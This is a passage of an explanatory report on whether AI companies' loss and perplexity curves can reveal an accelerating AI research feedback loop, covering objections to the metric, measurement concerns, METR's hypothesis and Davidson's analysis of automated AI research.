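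Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, which would let them evade a limit easily. He adds that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. The last objection concerns regulation, but the first two also apply to anyone who uses loss to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

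In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among models that predict text equally well, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

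OpenAI's curve may also contain measurement errors. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the test sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into units. It adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. If loss can stay nearly flat while capability grows quickly, a sevenfold acceleration in loss need not mean an equal one in capability.

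Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR said in a note of 5 December that two capability indices do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

A more direct approach is to examine each link in the feedback loop separately. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, does this with METR's earlier evidence of faster AI progress. The loop requires more capable AI to supply more research labour, that labour to increase total research effort, and that effort to improve AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against the strictest bottleneck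 theories.

The evidence made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Computing power for experiments could still run short later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.
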